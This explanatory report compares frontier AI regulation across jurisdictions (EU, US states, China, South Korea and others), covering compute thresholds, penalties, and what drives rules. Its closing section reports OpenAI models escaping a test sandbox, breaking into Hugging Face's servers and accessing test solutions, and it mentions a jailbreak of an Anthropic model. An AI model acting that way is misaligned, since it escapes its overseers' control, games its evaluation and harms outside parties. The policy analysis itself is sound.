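# What drives national regulation of frontier AI, and why countries' rules differ

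## What is a frontier AI rule, and what does it mean to say that something drives it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Governments began writing rules for these models in 2023, and their approaches differ. Three US states and the European Union now have statutes, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Britain has preferred guidance without legal penalties. The US federal government issued an executive order in 2023 and revoked it in 2025.

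People usually explain these choices by naming a cause, such as a startling new model, a lobbying campaign, fear of falling behind China, or anxious voters. These explanations are often too vague to check. For example, industry pressure might explain one clause of a statute but not why the statute exists.

### Why the frontier gets its own rules

"Frontier" is a relative word, and definitions of it differ. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), used it for foundation models (models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability in *Frontier AI Safety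 and Governance* (2026) and also covers specialised models and robots. A program that only predicts which molecules are toxic falls outside the 2023 definition, because a narrower law can deal with it, but could fall under the 2026 one. Neither definition would work in a statute, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that theirs was not precise enough for one.

Hiring software shows, by contrast, why governments treat frontier AI separately. *Annex III* of the EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Because the worry is specific, a regulator knows where the harm would occur and which employer to ask about it.

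A frontier model has no single intended purpose. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why rules about use would miss part of the danger. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, and testers may overlook them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread through theft, imitation or open release, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. All three are reasons to regulate developers before they release a model. Maldonado describes the resulting division, in which frontier laws cover how companies build a model and laws on hiring or discrimination cover how people use it. A CV-screening tool built on a frontier model can fall under both.

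### The compute threshold

Companies need to be able to tell whether a law applies to them. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a think-tank memo, notes that laws most often determine this by compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals.

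California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations if it uses every parameter for every token.

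Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The same paper says the main weakness is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less training compute, and developers can also use more compute later, when the model answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that reasons longer or samples many answers. It finds no existing threshold regime that imposes duties based on this later compute.

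The Biden administration adopted the 10^26 threshold in its 2023 executive order, when, as Maldonado notes, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are anywhere near right, a law with a fixed threshold will come to cover several times as many models without legislators voting to expand it. SB 53 provides only for a yearly review that ends in recommendations. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25, and models above it are presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

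### What there is to explain

"Why did California regulate frontier AI?" contains several questions, and each can have a different answer.

| Outcome | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Has the jurisdiction adopted any rule for frontier AI? | California has; many jurisdictions have not. |
| Timing | Why then? | Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. |
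| Coverage | Which models and companies fall under it? | SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. |
| Demands | What must they do? | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. |
| Legal force | Do legal penalties back the rule? | SB 53 creates civil penalties; a voluntary pledge does not. |
| Enforcement | Does an authority check compliance and act on breaches? | An agency may investigate, or leave the statute unused. |
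| Weakening or repeal | Has a government narrowed, delayed or withdrawn the rule? | President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. |

Here, a jurisdiction is any body with authority to make rules for a territory, whether a country, the EU or a US state. A binding rule is one backed by legal penalties. The phrase "AI regulation" is used for both binding and non-binding approaches. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) observes that it covers both Britain's "pro-innovation approach", which has no legally binding requirements, and the EU's AI Act, which has fines.

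Enforcement is harder to observe than the wording of a law. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Even these findings probably reflect the design of the arrangements more than their practice, because public information about them doesn't show how often they are used.

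Proposed rules are often weakened or withdrawn before they become law, so a study of only the laws now in force will miss what pressure against regulation prevented. One version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, regardless of its own compute. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, legislators dropped that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million after objections that the bill would stifle innovation. Early in 2025, the EU withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive.

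### Drivers, and what stands between them and a rule

A driver is a force that changes whether, when or in what form a government adopts, weakens or repeals a rule. Calling something a driver therefore implies that, without it, at least one row of the table would be different.

Much writing on AI policy uses "driver" more loosely. *Unpacking the drivers of artificial intelligence regulation* (Atoum and Altahat, 2025) sorts jurisdictions by "driving force" and calls the United States market-driven, China state-driven and the EU rights-driven. These labels are serviceable as descriptions but nearly circular as explanations, since the main evidence that the EU is rights-driven is the kind of law it passes. Fixed national labels also have trouble explaining change, such as the "market-driven" United States issuing the 2023 executive order and then revoking it.

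Nuclear power is a simpler example of how a driver works. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a major accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The German government decided to shut eight old reactors in the short term and phase out the rest. *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider, 2025) analyses this shift. The British government ordered a prompt safety review and continued to support new reactors. A study by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found that safety requirements generally rose worldwide, while national policies ranged from phase-out to expansion.

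Fukushima was a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that raises an issue on the political agenda. It was also a shared driver, because it affected several jurisdictions at once. People drew different lessons from it. Wittneben (2012), in *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy*, remarks that people used the accident both to justify nuclear power and to reconsider it.

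Something that differed between the countries must explain their different responses. One possibility is a mediating institution, which is a political or legal arrangement that determines how strongly a driver affects the rules in one jurisdiction. The electoral system is a plausible candidate. Germany's proportional system had given the anti-nuclear Greens seats in parliament and, from 1998, a share of government, while Britain's constituency system had given its Green Party one MP. But other differences between the countries could also explain the responses. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) compared Britain, Germany and Japan and considered energy supply, the wider political context and public attitudes to risk alongside institutions. *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) examined the same question in Germany, France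 and the United States.

The candidate drivers of frontier AI rules fall into four groups. New capabilities and incidents may alarm officials or show them that an earlier alarm was exaggerated. Commercial interests may lead companies to oppose a rule or to want one that suits them. Rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, may make leaders reluctant to burden their own developers. Public opinion may cause politicians to lose votes if they act, or if they fail to act. The groups overlap, since an incident can change public opinion and a lobbyist can cite competition with China.

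### Windows, capture and competition

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why governments suddenly act on issues they have neglected for years. He described three largely independent streams: problems that attract attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of office. A policy window is the short period in which the three come together and advocates can attach their proposal to a problem that has attracted attention. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, applies the idea to the attention that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and judges that the window was too small for what safety advocates tried to push through it. California enacted SB 53 ten months after Leicht reached this conclusion, so a second window may have opened,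 or the first may never have closed. The concept will fit any result unless analysts can identify a window by something other than the law that came out of it.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or regulators towards its own interest and away from the public's. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), a few firms each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, such as a licence requirement that keeps out newcomers, while the cost is spread over many customers who each lose too little to organise. Accusations of capture are common in AI policy. Leicht reports that critics called evaluation requirements capture because they matched the agendas of leading developers. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which argued for dedicated frontier rules, had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and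 Microsoft. But a rule that matches an industry's wishes is not necessarily capture, because the definition also requires a loss to the public, which needs separate evidence. For example, SB 53's findings acknowledge that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A cynic will conclude that the law was written to suit those developers, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

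Regulatory competition means governments adjusting their rules in response to other governments' rules. A government can loosen its rules to attract or keep companies. Competition can also make rules stricter, as when carmakers built to California's strict emission standards and other jurisdictions tightened theirs, a pattern that the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect". When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By Maldonado's account, amendments in March 2026 then replaced the definition in New York's RAISE Act with California's language. The change made the act neither clearly stricter nor clearly looser, because it widened coverage by removing a $100 million cost floor but narrowed it by excluding distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones).

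### Why the order of events is not enough

Explanations of regulation rely heavily on the order of events, such as a law following the release of a powerful model. The order of events can rule out a cause. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain why there was a bill, though it may help explain the duties on the most capable models that negotiators added later.

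The order of events alone can't show which earlier event was the real cause. In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated a nuclear phase-out about a decade before Fukushima, and a later conservative-led government had extended the reactors' lives shortly before the accident. Given that history, the accident may have reversed the extension and changed the timing of an exit that Germany had already chosen once. That is still a real effect, but a smaller one than ending German nuclear power.

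Two laws can follow the same event without both being responses to it. New York adopted its current definition of a frontier model after years of advances in AI, but it took the wording from California. A third factor can also make the cause hard to identify. Rapid adoption of AI could cause both more accidents and more lobbying, and a law passed after the accidents might be entirely a result of the lobbying. Governments also act on forecasts. Officials chose the 10^26 threshold before any model it would cover existed, so they were acting on an expectation, and expectations leave less evidence than accidents do.

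To show that something drove a rule, one has to estimate what the government would have done without it. Drafting records help, as do comparisons with similar jurisdictions where the driver was absent. Stated reasons are less helpful than they seem. For example, the findings in California's SB 53 cite an expert report commissioned by the governor and testimony on advances in model capabilities. These findings show which reasons legislators were willing to put on record, but legislators worried mainly about voters or companies could have approved the same text.

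## How far do national rules on frontier AI differ?

Regulatory divergence means that jurisdictions' rules differ in scope, legal force, duties or enforcement. Two jurisdictions can be similar in one of these respects and very different in another. For example, New York took its definition of a frontier model from California, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. South Korea and Japan both have general AI statutes, but only South Korea's can lead to a fine.

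As of late 2026, the table lists the main instruments that affect the most capable models. It leaves out most laws about particular uses, such as hiring. "General-purpose AI (GPAI) model" is the EU's legal term for a model that can perform many different tasks.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal force | Trigger for coverage | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
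| EU | AI Act, chapter on GPAI models | Binding | Any GPAI model; stricter duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation and copyright policy; for systemic risk also testing, mitigation and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| US federal government | Executive order; testing agreements with five developers | Voluntary | Developer agrees to take part | Give officials access to models before release | None | Order issued June 2026 |
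| California | SB 53 | Binding | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Binding once in force | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
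| Illinois | SB 315 | Binding | Frontier models | Safety framework; third-party evaluation | No confirmed figure | Approved in 2026 |
| China | Measures on generative AI services and on content labelling | Binding | Services offered to the public; no compute threshold | Algorithm filing, security assessment, labels on AI content | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law | August 2023; September 2025 |
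| UK | Testing by the AI Security Institute; no frontier AI statute | Voluntary | Developer agrees to take part | Allow tests | None | 2023 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree | Binding | 10^26 FLOP, plus tests of state of the art and severity | Assess and manage risks | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Statute without penalties for companies | AI in general | Cooperate with guidance and information requests | None | 2025 |
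| India | AI Governance Guidelines; amended IT rules | Guidelines voluntary; IT rules binding | AI in general; AI-generated content on online platforms | Platforms must remove and sometimes report unlawful content | Platform loses legal immunity for users' content | 2025; 2026 |

Five of these ten jurisdictions have passed binding rules for the companies that build frontier models: the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. China's rules are binding too, but they apply to services offered to the public.

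### What developers must do

The EU's duties have two layers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must document it, inform the companies that build on it and address copyright (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, test the model adversarially by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". A provider whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold can still argue that the model is an exception. Much of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice, which lists risks such as loss of control over a model and help with building weapons of mass destruction. The Code binds only the companies that sign it (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in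 Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

California's and New York's rules cover a narrower set of harms than the EU's. Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, notes that the EU's list also includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

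California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share most of their wording. Both require large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and makes them pay for the office that administers the law. CSIS finds no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act, while California has it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect a year later, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

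The reporting duties are narrower than they sound. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and the RAISE Act uses the same definition. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. On a plain reading, neither state requires a report of such a break-in unless someone is hurt, the damage is catastrophic, or the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

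Illinois requires third-party evaluation, which CSIS describes as a hard obligation in the state's law. Drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also required developers to hire outside evaluators at some point, but the final texts only require large developers to disclose how far they used them. The EU's AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluation either, according to CSIS. If Illinois enforces its requirement, it will be stricter on this point than the EU, which is otherwise the most demanding of the ten.

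South Korea's law has a threshold similar to California's but works differently. Under the Enforcement Decree, a model is covered only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and could have a severe impact. Schwab and colleagues note that the Korean act names no catastrophic risk such as weapons or loss of control, and that neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. When they wrote, the government was consulting on a notice that might fill part of that gap.

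Because thresholds differ, the same model can face different rules in different places. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^25 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk. In California, New York and South Korea, the model falls below the threshold, and its developer has none of the frontier duties.

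The penalties differ even more. For a violation, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, $1 million in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. California's maximum was $10 million before amendments to SB 53 reduced it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. South Korea's rule is binding, but a $20,000 fine can hardly be why a large developer would comply.

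*One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, describes a Chinese system of algorithm filing, labels on AI-generated content and separate measures for particular scenarios, such as deepfakes and human-like AI. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. California's rules, by contrast, cover models used only internally, and require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from them.

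The US federal government has no comprehensive AI statute. Its June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But it can still bind developers by other means. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026 it used an export-control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive restricted those models more directly than SB 53 restricts any frontier model, but a count of AI statutes alone would leave it out.

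### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

The table covers only ten jurisdictions, and most countries have no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that matter as markets or rule-makers but where no company has trained a frontier model. The sample includes the EU, Britain, South Korea, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

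The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. An instrument qualified if it defined GPAI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained provisions that respond to risks specific to GPAI. Provisions on loss of control or on help with weapons of mass destruction always counted. The researchers coded each relevant section of each instrument under four headings: assessing systemic risk; evaluating and verifying models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who bears the duty and how much legal force it has. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence to distinguish jurisdictions without a rule from those nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

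The paper identifies 101 instruments and 382 provisions across twenty jurisdictions. Of the provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are binding. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the jurisdictions, by its count, have no binding provision in force.

The ten jurisdictions with no binding GPAI law of their own include France and Germany, which are fully subject to the EU's AI Act. The total also seems to depend on whether two binding provisions in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection rules, count for the United Arab Emirates. If they do, the total falls to nine. A company selling a model would therefore face no binding GPAI rule in seven or eight of the ten.

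The twenty jurisdictions overlap considerably in the subjects they cover. Sixteen have provisions under at least three of the four headings, and eleven have provisions under all four, counting EU law for France and Germany. But coverage can be very thin, since one sentence in a strategy counts as a provision. Only five jurisdictions have more than one provision under every heading.

National rules differ more in scope. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or some part of it, and fifteen of those describe the technology or what it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a compute threshold and a power to designate particular models. Most prohibitions forbid a use of AI (90), while 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. The difference matters because a regulator can test for a capability before release, but usually learns of a forbidden use only after it has happened.

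National rules on frontier AI differ most in legal force. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only four of those require an evaluation. One or two of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample legally require developers to test their models. According to the paper's abstract, only the EU does, but its detailed findings also include Article 30 of the Korean act. The EU is also the only jurisdiction in the sample that legally requires developers to report serious incidents, though California requires this under state law.

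Schwab and colleagues took the mapping's definitions and headings partly from the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's full coverage. They also left out defence and national security. They recorded each section of a document separately, so a long guideline yields more provisions than a short statute.

Whether a rule is legally binding is also an imperfect guide to what companies feel obliged to do. Japan has no binding provisions in the dataset, despite its AI Promotion Act, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. This evidence comes from a few interviews and reviews and does not measure compliance, but it suggests that the real gap between Japan and South Korea is smaller than a count of binding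 provisions implies.

### What governments write in their strategies

Another way to compare countries is by what their governments say they want. Antoine and Chalmers analysed the national AI strategies of 56 countries in their LSE Business Review article *How countries write their AI futures*. They used x.Machina, a database of AI policy documents that they co-founded, and scored each country's most recent flagship strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring compared meaning and not just keywords, so two strategies could score alike even if they used different words.

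The countries fell into four clusters:

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, Japan, India, Singapore, Estonia |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, United Arab Emirates |

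The clusters do not match the American model led by innovation, the European one led by regulation and the Chinese one led by the state that commentators often describe. Japan and India are in the same cluster as China, although neither is usually said to follow a Chinese model, and Bangladesh is in the same cluster as the United States. Antoine and Chalmers attribute the mismatch to the labels, which describe different kinds of things. Innovation is something a government wants from AI, while regulation is a way of governing it, and many strategies include both.

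Strategy documents set out priorities and may include promises of money or legislation, but they are not legally binding. EU members appear in all four clusters (Germany in the first, Italy in the second, Estonia in the third and Finland in the fourth), yet the same AI Act binds developers in all of them. The clusters therefore don't show how countries' laws on frontier models differ.

Antoine and Chalmers argue that the three-model story will mislead anyone who uses it to anticipate regulation, and that the strategy texts are a more reliable basis for comparison. The first claim is plausible. Supporting the second would require testing whether countries with similar strategies go on to pass similar rules, and clustering the texts doesn't test this. A country's position on the map also depends on which document is chosen to represent it. The map uses the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United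 States, and Antoine and Chalmers say that the government's March 2026 legislative recommendations would put the country elsewhere.

### One country under several measures

How far national rules differ depends on what one counts, as Britain shows. It has no general AI statute, but Schwab and colleagues found sixteen British instruments, more than in any other jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU. Britain has 44 coded provisions, one fewer than Australia, and ranks third for binding provisions, behind the EU and Brazil. But all twelve of its binding provisions are in two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on providers of GPAI models.

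South Korea is a useful comparison because the order reverses.

| Measure | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments mapped | 16 | 5 |
| Coded provisions | 44 | 16 |
| Binding provisions | 12 | 8 |
| Binding duty on frontier developers | No | Yes |
| Strategy cluster | Growth-oriented | Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) |

Britain looks like the more active regulator on the first three measures. Only the fourth row covers legal duties for companies that train frontier models, and South Korea is ahead on that measure. The strategy texts agree with the fourth row in this comparison, but they would be a poor guide to Brazil, which is in the same growth-oriented cluster as Britain yet has the second-largest number of binding provisions in the mapping.

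These counts are all correct, but they don't show whether a particular company must do anything. A count of instruments shows how much official attention a subject gets, and a count of provisions shows how much detail officials have written down. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend comparing each country's whole portfolio of laws, guidance, institutions and funding, with legal force recorded separately. This is a sound way to avoid judging Britain by the one statute it lacks. It still evaluates what governments have written, because there is little other evidence for rules this new. Singer and colleagues observe that California has yet to settle how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports, so even laws with the same wording may work differently once agencies apply them.

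### The pattern to explain

Governments largely agree on what a careful developer does. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and voluntary company commitments, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. A developer that signed the voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit would recognise most of SB 53.

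The EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have chosen to impose legal duties on frontier AI developers. The US federal government, Britain, Japan and India rely mainly on cooperation or guidance, while China binds providers of AI services offered to the public. Among the jurisdictions that bind developers, the compute threshold varies by a factor of ten, and the maximum penalty for a large company varies by a factor of many thousands.

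California, the EU and South Korea all have binding rules on frontier AI, although California is home to several frontier companies and the EU and South Korea have none by the criterion of Schwab and colleagues. Within the United States, California and the federal government deal with the same companies and models but have reached opposite conclusions about whether rules should be legally binding.

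## Do new capabilities and accidents make governments regulate?

Two events in 2026 drew government responses. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. By December, the responses included a US executive order, a brief government block on two commercial models, questions from the European Commission and an accord signed at the White House. Members of Congress had also introduced several bills, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

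### How an event becomes a rule

An alarming event leads to a rule only if several other things happen after it.

| Step | What can stop the process here |
|---|---|
| A model shows a dangerous ability or does harm | Testers overlook the ability, or the harm is too small to notice |
| Someone discloses it | The developer has no duty to report it and stays quiet |
| People attribute it to frontier AI | It looks like ordinary hacking or human error |
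| Officials pay attention | Other news crowds it out, or earlier warnings proved false |
| A proposal is ready | Nobody has drafted one, or the draft deals with a different problem |
| A government adopts the proposal | Committees, vetoes, lobbying or an election block it |

The chances multiply along this chain. If, for illustration, each of the five steps after the event had an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous step had succeeded, about a third of events would lead to a rule (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the chance of adoption were only 10 per cent and the other four steps stayed at 80 per cent, the figure would fall to about 4 per cent.

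The Hugging Face break-in became public and was attributed to OpenAI's agents because both companies spoke publicly about it. Hugging Face announced that a system of autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*. No federal law required OpenAI to report the incident, and California's reporting duty probably didn't apply, since nobody was hurt. If OpenAI had kept quiet, officials might have treated the attack as an ordinary crime by unknown hackers.

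A new capability has no victim to report it, so officials depend on the developer's own tests, government testers or a warning from another company. The developer, the testers and the other company may each have reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger.

### Mythos, the executive order and the June suspension

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly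 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The order's official purpose is to promote innovation and deal with "new national security considerations" raised by advanced AI. It names no model or incident, so its text can't show that Mythos caused it. Its design is better evidence, because it identifies the most capable models by cyber capability alone, which was what stood out about Mythos. Biden's 2023 order, California's law and the EU's AI Act all use training compute instead. The administration had also shown little interest in frontier rules before April. In February, the White House called a frontier AI bill in Utah "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

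Some of the order's content was older than Mythos. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major models before release. It concludes that the order broadly continues a federal approach based on voluntary testing and existing powers. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), US lawyers call the order a marked departure from the administration's earlier approach. Both judgements can be right, because the government became more involved without giving the order more legal force. Mythos probably explains the order's timing and its focus on cyber capability, but it wasn't the source of the idea of testing models before release.

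The order also became weaker before Trump signed it, which shows that a shock can prompt a rule without determining what the rule requires. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Slaughter and May's account attributes to industry concerns.

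On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, which was much more forceful. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone.

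Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation covering exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers both uses novel. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the directive.

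The factual grounds are less clear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique mainly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the technique as minor, and outsiders couldn't check its account because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence at the time. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another US company had warned senior officials.

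A rival explanation is that the government was singling out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers suspected this, and that the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. If those observers were right, officials used the models' capabilities more to justify the directive than as their reason for issuing it. The directive covered one company's models, which fits both explanations.

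On 26 June, Commerce exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert reports that Commerce terminated the directive four days later, but Slaughter and May reports that restrictions on Mythos continued for organisations outside the United States. Also on 26 June, another developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government got this staged release without any new rule, and the developer's cooperation was formally voluntary. It may have been less voluntary in practice, since Commerce had just shown that it could restrict a company's product.

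### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company had been measuring how well the models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had loosened their safeguards to see the full extent of their ability. According to Clubic, the models found an unknown flaw in caching software, got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Clubic and Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) both report that the models accessed solutions to the test there. The attack took one weekend and tens of thousands of automated actions.

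Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or stop their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The sponsors cited the OpenAI incident and the June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

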